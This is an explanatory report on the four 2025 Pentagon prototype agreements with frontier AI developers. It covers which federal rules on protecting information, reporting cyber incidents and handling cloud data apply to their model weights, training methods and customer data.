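# Frontier AI Companies as Defense Contractors: What the 2025 Pentagon Awards Require Them to Report and Protect

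## What AI developers hold and how the Pentagon buys from them

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the summer of 2025, four of them (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI) each signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense to build prototypes for national security work. (The department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.) The Pentagon has long-standing rules for how companies that hold its information must protect it, whom they must tell when hackers get in, and how they must prove that the protections exist.

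Those rules were written to protect the government's secrets, such as drawings, plans and technical manuals. A frontier AI developer's most valuable asset is the trained model, which it made itself. Whether the rules also protect the model depends on whose information is on which of the developer's systems, and on what kind of agreement the Pentagon signed.

### What a developer keeps on its systems

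A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT or Claude, is essentially a very long list of numbers. Engineers start with random numbers and run huge amounts of text through the model, while a program repeatedly adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the model's predictions. The final numbers are called the *model weights*. To answer a question, a computer turns the words into numbers, combines them with the weights through many multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into words. Anyone who copies the weights can therefore run the model. The weights are also easy to carry. Developers rarely publish the sizes of their best models, but a trillion weights at two bytes each would take up two terabytes, which fits on one desktop hard drive.

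The four companies keep the weights of their strongest models private. A customer sends text through a website or a programming interface (an API) to a server that holds the weights, and gets text back.

A *base model* is one that a developer has trained for general commercial use, before any adaptation for a government customer. (Machine-learning researchers also use the term more narrowly, for a model that has not yet had its later rounds of training.) A *government version* is a model adapted for national security work. The best-known example is Claude Gov. Anthropic's June 2025 announcement, *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, says that it refuses less when users give it classified material, better understands intelligence and defense documents, and is stronger in languages and dialects important to national security. Only people who work in classified environments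 can use it. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) cites a person familiar with the product as saying that it can operate at the top secret level.

Anthropic's announcement describes how these models behave but not how the company made them. The usual method is fine-tuning, in which engineers take the base model's weights and continue training on a smaller set of chosen examples. This produces a second set of weights with most of the original's abilities, so a thief who took a fine-tuned government version would get much of the base model too. A developer can instead change only the settings around the weights, such as standing instructions and filters, in which case the government version and the base model share the same weights.

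Several other things on a developer's systems are worth stealing or protecting:

- Source code, meaning the programs that train the models and run them.
- Training data, which the company has collected, bought or generated.
- Training methods. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organization RAND, use the term "algorithmic insights" for the know-how that makes models better or cheaper. Such know-how is scattered across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Some of it is so compact that it could leak through an overheard phone call.
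- Customer data: the questions people type, the documents they upload, the answers they get, and the logs of all this. When the customer is a Pentagon office and the model runs on the company's own servers, this is where the government's information comes into the company's hands.

### Why a state would steal weights

According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the holder of a stolen weight file can run the model, fine-tune it and draw value from it with no further research, while a stolen training method is useful only to someone with enough chips, data and engineers to train a model with it. They add that a good method can be worth more than any single model in the long run, because it carries over to the next generation. RAND's earlier study, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), described the weights as the "crown jewels" of a developer's work because they are the product of all the company's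 spending on data, algorithms and computing power.

A government has further reasons to steal a model's weights. When it runs its own copy, the developer can't suspend its account or read its logs, and its engineers can train away the model's refusals to help with, say, a cyberattack. If the other side's armed forces use the same model or a closely related one, the government can search its copy for inputs that make the model fail. The weights also reveal some of the methods used to make them. Finally, a thief can take models that nobody outside the company has used. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that these internal models are a greater danger than the public ones, which get more attention.

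RAND's 2024 study graded the protection of model weights on a five-level security scale. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level three. According to Faisal's (2026) summary of the story, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, a company at that level can keep out criminal gangs but cannot reliably stop skilled hackers who work for a government. The ratings come from two unnamed people, so they are a rough indication at best.

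Weight theft is easy to confuse with *distillation*, which US officials have complained about much more loudly. A company distills a rival's model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. When the White House accused Chinese actors of distillation in April 2026, The Next Web pointed out that it does not require stealing weights or breaking into servers. The White House memo said the actors used proxy accounts to avoid detection, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that, according to the agencies, the six had extracted billions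 of tokens (fragments of text) from US models since 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness.

The remedies for distillation and weight theft also differ. Against distillation, the agencies recommended detecting suspicious use, changing how models respond to it, and sharing intelligence between companies. Securing the servers that store the weights is very effective against someone trying to steal the file, but does little to stop someone who gets access as a customer. The Pentagon's rules are mostly about protecting stored information.

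### Three kinds of information

US law sorts the information on a company's computers by how sensitive it is and who owns it. For AI developers, ownership matters more than sensitivity.

Under the U.S. Code (2021), a company's recipe for training next year's commercial model is a trade secret if the company has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it. The definition covers formulas, methods, programs and codes in any form of storage, which is broad enough to include model weights. Trade secret law is directed at those who steal secrets. An owner that protects its secret poorly may lose the right to sue over it, but does not thereby break a duty to the government, and no inspector checks the owner's security.

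**Controlled unclassified information (CUI)** is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. An example is a technical drawing of a military aircraft part that is not secret enough to classify but is subject to export restrictions. The National Archives runs the CUI program for the whole executive branch. Its *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* glossary defines CUI to include information that the government creates or possesses, and information that someone else creates or possesses for or on behalf of the government. The definition excludes information that a company keeps in its own systems, unless it came from an agency or was created or possessed by or for one.

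The exclusion appears to cover a base model that a developer trained with its own money for the general market. A government version is a harder case, because the Pentagon may have supplied the data and paid for the extra training. Lawyers already expect disputes over who owns the result. In National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026), the law firm Bradley warned that the government may treat fine-tuned weights as developed under its contract even if the base model was entirely commercial, and that no regulation settles the question. Such disputes concern ownership and licenses rather than security, but both issues depend on similar facts about who made the model and for whom.

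**Classified information** includes, for example, a plan for a military operation marked Secret. President Obama's Executive Order 13526 of 2009 lets an official classify information only if, among other conditions, the United States government owns it, controls it, produced it, or had it produced. (The Atomic Energy Act covers nuclear weapons information separately.) A company cannot classify its own trade secrets, however dangerous they would be in the wrong hands. An official cannot classify a commercial model that the government does not own or control and had no role in producing, even if its theft would hurt the country.

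So the strength of the legal duty to protect information may not match the information's value. A company may have to meet federal security requirements for a routine maintenance manual but not for a model on another of its servers that was very expensive to train.

### Three ways of buying

The Pentagon traditionally buys through a *procurement contract*, such as one in which the Army hires a company to write a program that tracks its spare parts. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) governs these contracts across the government, and the Pentagon adds its own supplement, the DFARS. Both contain standard clauses, which are numbered blocks of text that a contracting officer puts into the contract when certain conditions hold. Companies can rarely negotiate them. The Pentagon imposes most of its cybersecurity duties on contractors through these clauses.

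The Pentagon can also buy an *off-the-shelf commercial product or cloud service*, such as a chatbot subscription available to any business. This purchase is usually a procurement contract too, but with fewer clauses and terms closer to those that ordinary customers accept. The *Contracting Cone*, a guide from the Defense Acquisition University, where the Pentagon trains its buyers, lists commercial purchases among the methods under the FAR.

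The Pentagon often gets AI models through an intermediary, without signing anything with the developer. When the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2025), announced the four awards, it also described other routes to AI models, including an Army workspace that runs on technology from Ask Sage and data platforms, such as Maven Smart System, with models built in. It was also working with the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, on buying for the whole government. Claude was already on classified networks inside software from Palantir, a data analysis company. When an intermediary signs the contract, the developer may be only its supplier, and which of the contract's duties apply to the developer depends on what the intermediary must pass down.

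The four awards were *prototype agreements*, a less familiar form. Their legal name is "other transactions" because they are not standard contracts, grants or cooperative agreements, but they still bind both sides. The announcements can be confusing because CDAO spoke of "contract awards", while Anthropic described its own as a two-year prototype other transaction agreement.

The power to sign one comes from section 4022 of title 10, the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*. "Prototype" suggests a first test aircraft, but the statute also counts a "pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes". Trying out an existing AI model on military work fits that description. The Pentagon must meet at least one of four conditions:

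- a "nontraditional" contractor or a nonprofit research institution takes a significant part in the project;
- every significant participant outside the government is a small business or a nontraditional contractor;
- sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost;
- a senior procurement official finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the arrangement.

If the Pentagon expects a project to cost more than $100 million but no more than $500 million, a senior official must also find in writing that using this authority is essential to the project's success. If the prototype succeeds and the original selection was competitive, the Pentagon can award a production deal without a new competition.

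Such agreements appeal to technology companies because the FAR and many standard contract requirements do not automatically apply. DAU cautions that they are still not "anything goes" instruments, since fiscal law and the Procurement Integrity Act apply to them as well as to standard contracts. Above $5 million, with some exceptions, Congress's chief auditor also gets a right to examine the company's records. These safeguards deal with money, fairness and ethics, but Section 4022 itself sets no cybersecurity standard. A duty to secure systems or report a breach has to come from the negotiated text or from another law that applies regardless of the type of agreement.

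### What makes a company a defense contractor

The law defines several kinds of defense contractor for different purposes, although news coverage tends to treat the term as a single status. For example, a "nontraditional defense contractor" is a company that has gone at least a year without a Pentagon contract or subcontract subject to the full federal cost accounting standards. Because the test concerns accounting, a very large company can pass it. Bradley's lawyers make a similar point about AI in National Law Review, writing that "AI contracting" has no legal category of its own and is governed by existing rules on cybersecurity, data rights, export controls and supply chains.

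A company's duties depend on its agreement, the information it handles, and its clearances. Some duties come from clauses, which bind only companies whose agreements contain them. Under the National Archives definitions, almost any written arrangement, including a license or a memorandum of understanding, can carry requirements for handling controlled unclassified information (CUI), so a prototype agreement can too. Before a company can work with classified information, the government must clear both the company and the employees involved. The company then accepts oversight and reporting duties that sellers of ordinary software do not have.

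A developer can be in several of these positions at once. It may sell chatbot subscriptions through a reseller with almost no special duties, while one engineering team fine-tunes a model on controlled Pentagon documents and a few cleared employees support a government version on a classified network. Each duty applies to certain people, servers and files, and the servers that hold the base model's weights may not be subject to any of these duties.

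## The reporting and protection rules in force before the awards

When the Pentagon signed the four awards, one clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, contained most of a contractor's duties to protect unclassified defense information and report computer break-ins. The Pentagon began using an early version in its contracts in November 2013 and expanded it in August 2015. According to the Federal Register notice, the expansion carried out two then-recent laws and added a separate clause for cloud services. A proposed rule in the Federal Register (2025) describes 252.204-7012 as the way the Pentagon applies the government-wide controlled unclassified information (CUI) program to its contractors.

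DoD's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) regarding the implementation of DFARS Subpart 204.73* (2020) gives the clause two purposes: to have contractors protect the Pentagon's controlled information on their own computers from intruders, and to let the Pentagon determine what it has lost when that fails.

### Which information and which computers

The text of the clause, DFARS's *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), protects *covered defense information*. To count, information must be unclassified and subject to official controls. It may be technical data or software with a military or space use whose distribution the Pentagon restricts, or it may fall into another category in the National Archives' CUI registry. It must also have one of two links to the contract:

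- The Pentagon, or someone acting for it, provided the information to support the contractor's work, and the contract marks or otherwise identifies it.
- The contractor, or someone acting for it, collected, developed, received, transmitted, used or stored the information in support of that work.

A restricted repair manual that the Army gives the contractor has the first link, and a new restricted manual that the contractor's engineers write for the Army has the second. The second link is worded broadly and does not depend on a marking, but DoD reads it narrowly. It takes "in support of" to cover what a contractor uses or produces to make what the Pentagon is buying, and to exclude the contractor's personnel and accounting records.

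The Pentagon office that needs the work should decide in advance what covered information the contractor will receive or create, and put that in the contract. But the law firm Troutman writes that agencies have struggled to tell contractors which information is covered, so contractors end up having to press officials for an answer.

A *covered contractor information system* is an unclassified system that a contractor owns, or that is operated by or for the contractor, and that processes, stores or transmits covered defense information. A single restricted file can therefore bring a whole network under the clause. A company can limit its duties by keeping the Pentagon's files on a separate network, since its other systems then fall outside the definition. Cleared companies follow separate rules for incidents on classified systems, according to the 2016 Federal Register notice.

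Contracting officers must put the clause in every procurement contract except those solely for commercially available off-the-shelf items. DoD defines these as commercial items sold in substantial quantities on the open market and offered to the government without modification. Its example is standard software that comes with a standard manual. Stamping a restricted-distribution label on the manual's cover does not make it covered defense information.

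If the Pentagon orders substantive changes to a commercial product, the exception no longer applies and information about the changes may need protection. The standard product and its data still do not need protection. This distinction will matter for government versions of AI models.

The clause can also be in a contract and have no practical effect. DoD explains that a contractor has to meet the security standard only if it handles covered defense information on its own systems. A contractor whose staff work with that information entirely on government computers does not have to secure its own network to that standard.

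### The duty to protect

Contractors must give covered systems "adequate security". For a contractor's internal systems, this means at least NIST SP 800-171, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) with 110 requirements. Among other things, a company must:

- require a second proof of identity, besides a password, for network access and for administrators' accounts;
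- block network traffic by default and allow only what it has approved;
- encrypt controlled information in transit, unless it has other physical safeguards;
- train employees to recognize signs of an insider threat;
- write a system security plan that describes the system's boundaries and how the company meets each requirement.

The standard mostly sets goals and leaves the method to the company. For example, DoD says a company may store controlled information unencrypted in a data center if it protects the information in another approved way. A company that thinks a requirement does not apply to it, or that has an equally effective alternative, can ask the Pentagon's chief information officer to approve a variance. If a company uses an outside cloud provider for covered defense information, the provider must meet requirements equivalent to the Moderate baseline of FedRAMP, the government's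 program for vetting cloud services.

The printed clause requires contractors to follow whichever version of the standard is in effect when the Pentagon invites offers. NIST was about to publish Revision 3 in May 2024, which would have changed the requirements for new contracts almost immediately. On May 2 the Pentagon issued a class deviation, an order telling contracting officers to use different text from the printed regulation. This kept contractors on Revision 2, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *Not So Fast, NIST* (2024). Revision 3 came out on May 14, according to Clark Hill's *DOD Issues Class Deviation Regarding Cyber Security Requirements*, but the Pentagon still required Revision 2 when it made the AI awards.

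For years the Pentagon largely took contractors' word that they met the standard. In 2020 it treated a signature on the contract as the company's attestation, and a company could sign with some requirements unmet if it had documented plans to meet them. The Pentagon also assessed some contractors itself. By mid-2025, companion clauses required an assessment of each relevant system within the past three years and a score in a government database. The assessment could be a self-assessment. (CMMC, the certification program that entered contracts in November 2025, was meant to make the checks stricter.) If a contractor fails to comply, the Pentagon can withhold payment, end the contract or seek to bar the company from future ones, and the company could also face civil and criminal penalties.

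### What triggers a report

Two definitions determine when a contractor must report. A *compromise* is the disclosure of information to unauthorized people, or a violation of a system's security policy in which someone may have disclosed, changed, destroyed, lost or improperly copied something. A *cyber incident* is an action taken through computer networks that results in a compromise or an "actual or potentially adverse effect" on a system or the information on it.

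A contractor must report a cyber incident when it discovers that the incident affects a covered system or the covered defense information there. (A separate trigger, for contractors that provide critical military logistics, appears below with the statute behind it.) Because a potential effect is enough, a company cannot wait for proof that someone stole a file. DoD gives several examples:

- If antivirus software catches a malicious file during download, there is no incident.
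- If the software finds the file later, in a scan of the system, there is an incident and the company must report it.
- If malware gets onto a workstation that holds no covered defense information but belongs to a covered system, the company must report that too, even if the malware has not run. An intruder could use the workstation to reach the rest of the system.
- If malware runs only inside a sandbox, an isolated space for testing suspicious files, the protection has worked and there is no incident.

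The trigger also has gaps. An employee who walks out with a disk of restricted drawings has compromised them but may not have caused a "cyber incident", because the definition requires actions through computer networks. The clause also doesn't cover an intrusion confined to a network that holds no covered defense information, however valuable the network's contents are. A later section discusses how this applies to model weights.

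The contractor has 72 hours from discovery to report an incident, but the clause does not define discovery, and the deadline never starts if the company doesn't notice the intruder. The law firm Troutman cites a count by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, of more than 12,000 cyber incidents that the Pentagon and its contractors reported between 2015 and 2021. The firm believes these are a small fraction of the total because most contractors lack the monitoring to notice many of the attacks on them. Troutman sells compliance advice, so it has some interest in saying this, but it seems right that the reporting rule works only as well as a company's own detection.

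Companies file reports through DIBNet, a Pentagon website. A company that doesn't have all the facts after 72 hours should report what it knows and follow up later. The May 2024 text of the clause also requires the reporter to hold a special digital certificate, although the Pentagon had dropped that requirement from a parallel regulation in March 2024. It replaced the certificate with an account on its procurement website because the certificate cost about $175 a year (Federal Register, 2024).

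### What the government may collect and share

A contractor that discovers an incident must look for compromised covered defense information by identifying the compromised computers, data and user accounts, and by checking any other systems on its network that the intruder may have reached. If it isolates malware, it must send a copy to the DoD Cyber Crime Center. It must also keep images (exact copies) of the affected systems, along with relevant monitoring data, for at least 90 days after submitting the report. During that time the Pentagon can ask for the images or decline them.

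On request, the company must also give the Pentagon access to any further information or equipment that a forensic analysis requires. The Pentagon says it will not normally need to enter a cloud data center if the provider has preserved good system images, but it will not rule it out. It can then carry out a damage assessment to determine what an adversary could do with the lost information.

The Cyber Crime Center reviews each report, looks for trends and sends a copy to the contracting officers whose contracts are involved. They pass it on to the offices that are paying for the work. The clause also lets the Pentagon share what it learns quite widely. Information that the company created for its own purposes can go to:

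- organizations whose missions the incident may affect;
- those who can help diagnose or contain it;
- counterintelligence and law enforcement agencies;
- others for national security purposes, including other defense companies;
- support contractors who have accepted limits on its use.

The incident report counts as information created by or for DoD, so the government may also use it for any other lawful government purpose. The Pentagon must guard against unauthorized release of trade secrets, and the company should mark them as far as it can. In an authorized release, the Pentagon should include only the company information that the purpose requires. A developer that reports a break-in should therefore expect several agencies, and possibly some outside companies, to learn about it.

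The same duties apply to subcontractors. A contractor must include the clause, essentially unchanged, in any subcontract that involves covered defense information, including one for a commercial product. The subcontractor reports directly to the Pentagon and gives the contractor above it only the report number, unless the subcontract requires more. The Pentagon says covered defense information may not go on the systems of a subcontractor that refuses the clause, and it encourages contractors to share as little of this information with subcontractors as they can.

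### An example: from discovery to day 90

Suppose a software company is adapting its repair-scheduling program for the Army and keeps restricted helicopter manuals on a file server. On Monday, April 14, 2025, an intruder tricks an engineer into opening a malicious file. Nobody notices, so the company doesn't have to report anything yet.

At 4 p.m. on Friday, May 2, a routine scan finds the malware on the engineer's workstation. The workstation holds no manuals, but it is part of the same system as the file server, so the company must report. It has until 4 p.m. on Monday, May 5, because weekends count toward the clause's deadline.

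Over the weekend the security team finds that the intruder used the engineer's account to open the file server, but it can't tell whether the intruder took any manuals. It also finds signs of the intruder on a server with the source code of an unrelated commercial product. The clause requires the team to examine that server too, in case it held covered defense information. If the intruder had reached only that server, and it had been on a separate network with no such information, the clause would not have required a report.

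The company files its report at noon on May 5. It sends the malware to the Cyber Crime Center and saves images of the workstation and both servers. On May 14 it finds evidence that the intruder copied 40 manuals, and it files a follow-up report. On June 10 the Pentagon asks for the file server's image and begins a damage assessment.

The 90 days run from the report rather than the discovery, so they end on August 3 instead of July 31. The clause does not specify whether a follow-up report restarts the count. A cautious company would keep the images until August 12, 90 days after the follow-up report.

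### When the company is the Pentagon's cloud provider

The software company in the example used its own computers to make a product. An AI developer may instead run a model on its servers and let Pentagon staff use it over a network. The Pentagon is then buying a cloud service, and a different clause, 252.239-7010, sets the security requirements. According to DoD, the cloud clause applies when a company processes data on the Pentagon's behalf, while NIST SP 800-171 applies when a contractor uses its own internal cloud to design a product such as a tanker aircraft. One developer could do both kinds of work at the same time.

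The cloud clause, DFARS's *Cloud Computing Services* (2023), requires the provider to follow the Pentagon's Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide. The guide grades services by *Impact Level*, based on the sensitivity of the data they may hold. Level 2 is for public and other low-risk data, Level 4 for controlled unclassified information, Level 5 for more sensitive unclassified data, and Level 6 for data up to Secret. A provider normally needs a provisional authorization from the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, before the Pentagon can buy its service. Under 252.204-7012, by contrast, the Pentagon long relied on the contractor's signed commitment to comply.

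| | 252.204-7012 | 252.239-7010 |
|---|---|---|
| **Security standard** | NIST SP 800-171 for internal systems | Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide |
| **What the company must report** | Incidents that affect a covered system or its covered defense information | All incidents related to the cloud service under the contract |
| **Deadline** | 72 hours from discovery | None in the clause |
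| **Preservation of images** | At least 90 days from the report | At least 90 days from the report |

The cloud clause has a broader reporting trigger because it applies whether or not the system holds controlled information. If an intruder gets into a service that Pentagon staff use only to edit routine press releases, the provider still has to report it. The cloud clause sets no deadline, but the 72-hour limit in 252.204-7012 appears to apply as well if the service holds covered defense information. DoD notes that contracts for information technology services contain both clauses, and under 252.204-7012 some systems operated for the government are covered systems.

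The cloud clause also limits how the provider may use data. "Government data" includes anything the government creates or obtains in its official business, whether or not it is sensitive. "Government-related data" is what the provider creates or obtains by storing, processing or communicating government data, except for the provider's business records and for software or algorithms "not uniquely applied" to the government data. The provider may use government-related data only to run the service, unless the contracting officer approves another use in writing. If the provider is an AI developer, the questions that Pentagon staff type would probably be government data, and the logs of their sessions would probably be government-related data. The developer would then need written permission to train its next commercial model on those logs.

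Other terms are stricter than those in 252.204-7012. The provider must keep government data in the United States or its outlying areas unless the data is on Pentagon premises or the contracting officer allows another location. It must promptly tell the contracting officer if anyone else seeks access to the data, even by subpoena, and must give the government access to the facilities that hold it when there is an audit or investigation. All these terms also apply to subcontractors that may provide cloud services, so they can apply to a developer even when another company signed the Pentagon contract.

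### New clause numbers in 2026

Anyone who looks up these rules now will find some of them under different numbers. As part of a wider rewrite of federal procurement rules, DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* created a new DFARS part 240 on information security, effective February 1, 2026. MSLaw's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR 'Overhaul'*, a post by lawyers at Miles & Stockbridge, lists the main changes:

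- Subpart 204.73, the instructions to contracting officers on safeguarding and incident reporting, became 240.370.
- Clause 252.204-7020, on the Pentagon's assessments of contractors, became 252.240-7997.
- The Pentagon deleted 252.204-7019, which had told bidders that they needed a current assessment.
- FAR 52.204-21, a set of 15 basic safeguards for less sensitive contract information across the government, became 52.240-93.

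Clause 252.204-7012 kept the same number and requirements. A July 2026 revision, DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), confirmed that Revision 2 of NIST SP 800-171 was still the baseline. Older contracts may keep the old clause numbers for years.

### The law behind the clauses, and prototype agreements

In December 2014, Congress passed one of the laws behind the 2015 expansion, now section 391 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Reporting on cyber incidents with respect to networks and information systems*. Its reporting duty covers only "operationally critical" contractors, those the Secretary of Defense has designated as critical suppliers of transport or logistics for military operations. They must report every cyber incident on any of their networks, whether or not it affected Pentagon information. The report must describe the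 intruder's method, the information compromised and the effect on the company's ability to do its work.

Section 391 protects companies more than the clause does. It lets the Pentagon demand access only to find out whether an intruder took information created by or for the department, and what was taken. It also protects designated contractors from lawsuits over their compliance, and in 2021 Congress extended that protection to compliance with 252.204-7012. The duty and the protection apply to an AI developer only if the Pentagon designates it. Designation is unlikely for a general chatbot but can't be ruled out for every AI product, because the contractors the Pentagon can designate include information technology providers essential to running wartime transport and supply.

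The regulation at part 236 of title 32 matters more for the AI awards. Procurement clauses do not automatically apply to prototype agreements, which left a gap in the reporting duty. The Pentagon closed most of that gap in October 2015 with an interim rule in the Federal Register (2015) that extended mandatory reporting to every form of agreement.

The current text, section 236.4 in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), *Mandatory cyber incident reporting procedures*, explicitly covers "other transaction agreements." If covered defense information is on a contractor's covered systems or passes through them, the agreement must include reporting requirements identical to those in the section. These closely follow clause 252.204-7012. Contractors must report incidents within 72 hours, send any malware they find to the Cyber Crime Center, keep system images for 90 days, and give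 the Pentagon access for forensic analysis on request.

However, section 236.4 does not carry over the duty to protect. It does not mention NIST SP 800-171, so a prototype agreement could require a developer to report a break-in within three days without requiring it to meet that security standard. The parties can also negotiate different reporting terms where the law allows, because the agreement then prevails over section 236.4 if the two conflict.

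The rule is less clear when an agreement omits the reporting terms. The section's opening paragraph covers what agreements must contain, which suggests that the duty to report comes from the agreement. But the introduction to the regulation, eCFR's *Department of Defense (DoD) Defense Industrial Base (DIB) Cybersecurity (CS) Activities* (2015), says that it "requires all DoD contractors" to report, and the regulation defines a contractor as anyone who has accepted any type of agreement to provide research, supplies or services to DoD. On that reading, a developer with covered defense information would have to report even if its agreement had no reporting terms. This second reading seems somewhat stronger, though a company's lawyers could reasonably argue for the first.

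All other reporting under part 236 is voluntary. The regulation encourages contractors to share signs of an attack even when no covered defense information is involved, and it offers eligible companies threat information from the government through a voluntary program. A developer that loses something valuable of its own may report the loss through that program, but part 236 does not require it to.

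## June and July 2025: four prototype agreements and the duties they carry

On June 16, 2025, the Pentagon's daily list of new awards included a $200 million agreement with OpenAI. The next day, an official said that more partnerships with AI companies would follow, according to the trade news site DefenseScoop. On July 14, the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, announced awards of the same size to Anthropic, Google and xAI.

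All four awards are prototype agreements, so the standard security clauses do not apply automatically. Each company's duties depend largely on the terms it agreed to with the Pentagon, and the government has released the four agreements only in part.

### The money

| Company | Who signed | Agreement number | Start date | Ceiling | Committed at signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Public Sector LLC | HQ0883-25-9-0012 | June 16, 2025 | $200,000,000 | $1,999,998 |
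| Google | Google Public Sector LLC | HQ0883-25-9-0013 | July 15, 2025 | $200,000,000 | $1,999,998 |
| Anthropic | Anthropic PBC | HQ0883-25-9-0014 | July 15, 2025 | $200,000,000 | $1,999,998 |
| xAI | AIQ Phase LLC | HQ0883-25-9-0015 | July 15, 2025 | $200,000,000 | $1,999,998 |

These details come from the official notices, which the contract database HigherGov reproduces next to the government's spending records. The OpenAI notice (*HQ08832590012*) describes a fixed-amount agreement to develop prototype AI for "both warfighting and enterprise domains", where "enterprise" means the Pentagon's ordinary office work. The Google and Anthropic notices (*HQ08832590013* and *HQ08832590014*) are almost identical. OpenAI's own announcement sounded milder. Its examples were health care for service members and their families, data on programs and purchases, and cyber defense.

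None of the notices names xAI. The fourth, in HigherGov's *HQ08832590015*, names AIQ Phase LLC, a San Francisco company. xAI was one of the four recipients CDAO announced, and the other three notices match the other three recipients, so AIQ Phase is almost certainly the company through which xAI signed.

The ceiling is the most the Pentagon can spend under an agreement, while an obligation is money it has legally committed. At signing, the Pentagon obligated 1 percent of each ceiling, or about $8 million of a possible $800 million across the four agreements. It would reach the full amount only by exercising every option on all four. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* noted at the time that this was not guaranteed.

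Public records show little later spending. The record of the OpenAI award, last modified on March 31, 2026, shows total obligations of $1,999,999, one dollar more than at signing. The Pentagon had also moved the end date from June 2026 to June 2027. By March 2026, OpenAI had agreed to extend the work to classified networks, so the Pentagon either had not yet committed money for that or was paying for it in a way this record doesn't show. As of October 2025, the records for Google, Anthropic and xAI showed only the original sum.

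OpenAI's largest known payment from the Pentagon came from a separate agreement with US Cyber Command, which runs military operations in computer networks. The one-year prototype agreement, signed in October 2025, is for "AI platform training". HigherGov's *HB00012690001* lists its value as $3.5 million, all of it obligated. The journalist Jack Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, called it the company's largest public payout from the federal government and complained that people need a government login to see the disclosure. Public spending data is therefore a rough guide to how much work a company does for the Pentagon. It also doesn't show the Cyber Command agreement's security terms, which could differ from those in the CDAO award.

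The small initial payments probably affected bargaining over security. According to Breaking Defense, OpenAI was bringing in revenue at a rate of $10 billion a year in June 2025, or $2 million in less than two hours. A payment of that size would not persuade a company to rebuild its corporate network. If the Pentagon had leverage over the companies' security, it came from the remaining $198 million and the prospect of a much larger production deal.

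### Why the Pentagon used prototype agreements

In a 2017 law, printed as a note to section 4022 of the U.S. Code, Congress told the Secretary of Defense to establish a preference for prototype agreements in science, technology and prototyping programs where the Secretary considers them appropriate. These agreements also suit a buyer that needs to move quickly. CDAO signed the awards under its own acquisition authority and presented this as proof that the Pentagon could buy as fast as technology changes.

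Section 4022 also requires more approvals for larger projects. For each $200 million award, the head of the contracting office had to find personally and in writing that the authority was essential to the project's success. A single project expected to cost $800 million would have required a stricter finding, that the authority was essential to "critical national security objectives", and 30 days' advance notice to the congressional defense committees. The four companies are competitors, which is an ordinary reason for separate agreements, but the arrangement also let the Pentagon commit as much as $800 million to AI work without that notice.

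Section 4022 also required the Pentagon to meet one of its conditions on who takes part. HigherGov's records list significant participation by a "nontraditional" contractor for all four awards. They also list all four recipients as large businesses, which can qualify as nontraditional because the test is based on accounting.

Government auditors may have less access than the size of the awards suggests. The $200 million ceilings seem to put the awards above the $5 million threshold for required audit access, although the first payments alone do not. However, a company is exempt if it has made no other agreement in the past year that gives a government body audit access. The head of the contracting office can also waive the requirement after explaining the reasons to Congress. Any audit right expires three years after the final payment.

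### How a security duty gets into the agreement

The instruction to insert clause 252.204-7012 covers only procurement contracts. Soon after the Pentagon finalized its reporting rule for all types of agreement, the law firm blog Inside Government Contracts (2016) told companies with other types of agreement to expect separate reporting terms, but said it was unclear when these would appear.

Without default terms, the terms the two sides negotiate matter much more. A Lawfare article on the AI deals adds that a developer that deals directly with the Pentagon has different leverage from one whose model is part of another contractor's platform.

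The Pentagon can write equivalent duties into a prototype agreement. Under the regulation in the eCFR, the agreement can either incorporate the incident-reporting requirements by reference or state them in full. The drafting can make a large difference. Suppose the Pentagon sends a developer 500 controlled questions about aircraft maintenance to test a model. The developer stores them on a research server, and an intruder gets in.

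- If the agreement incorporates all of clause 252.204-7012, the developer must report the break-in within 72 hours. It must also already have secured the server to the NIST SP 800-171 standard.
- If the agreement includes only the regulation's reporting terms, the developer has the same 72 hours, but it has not broken the agreement by having a poorly protected server, unless some other term sets a standard.
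- If the parties wrote their own terms, such as notice within 24 hours and a commercial security certificate, those terms prevail over the regulation as far as the law allows.
- If the agreement is silent, the Pentagon has left out terms that the regulation requires, and lawyers could argue over whether the developer must report anyway.

The parties also negotiate rights in data and software, which affect security because they help determine who holds copies of a model. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) argues that the Pentagon needs military AI systems it can modify and upgrade, and that it has pursued conflicting strategies for getting the intellectual property rights to do so. To retrain a model without the developer's help, the Pentagon or another contractor would need the weights. A broad license could therefore put the weights on more computers than a narrow one,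 which would keep them with the developer.

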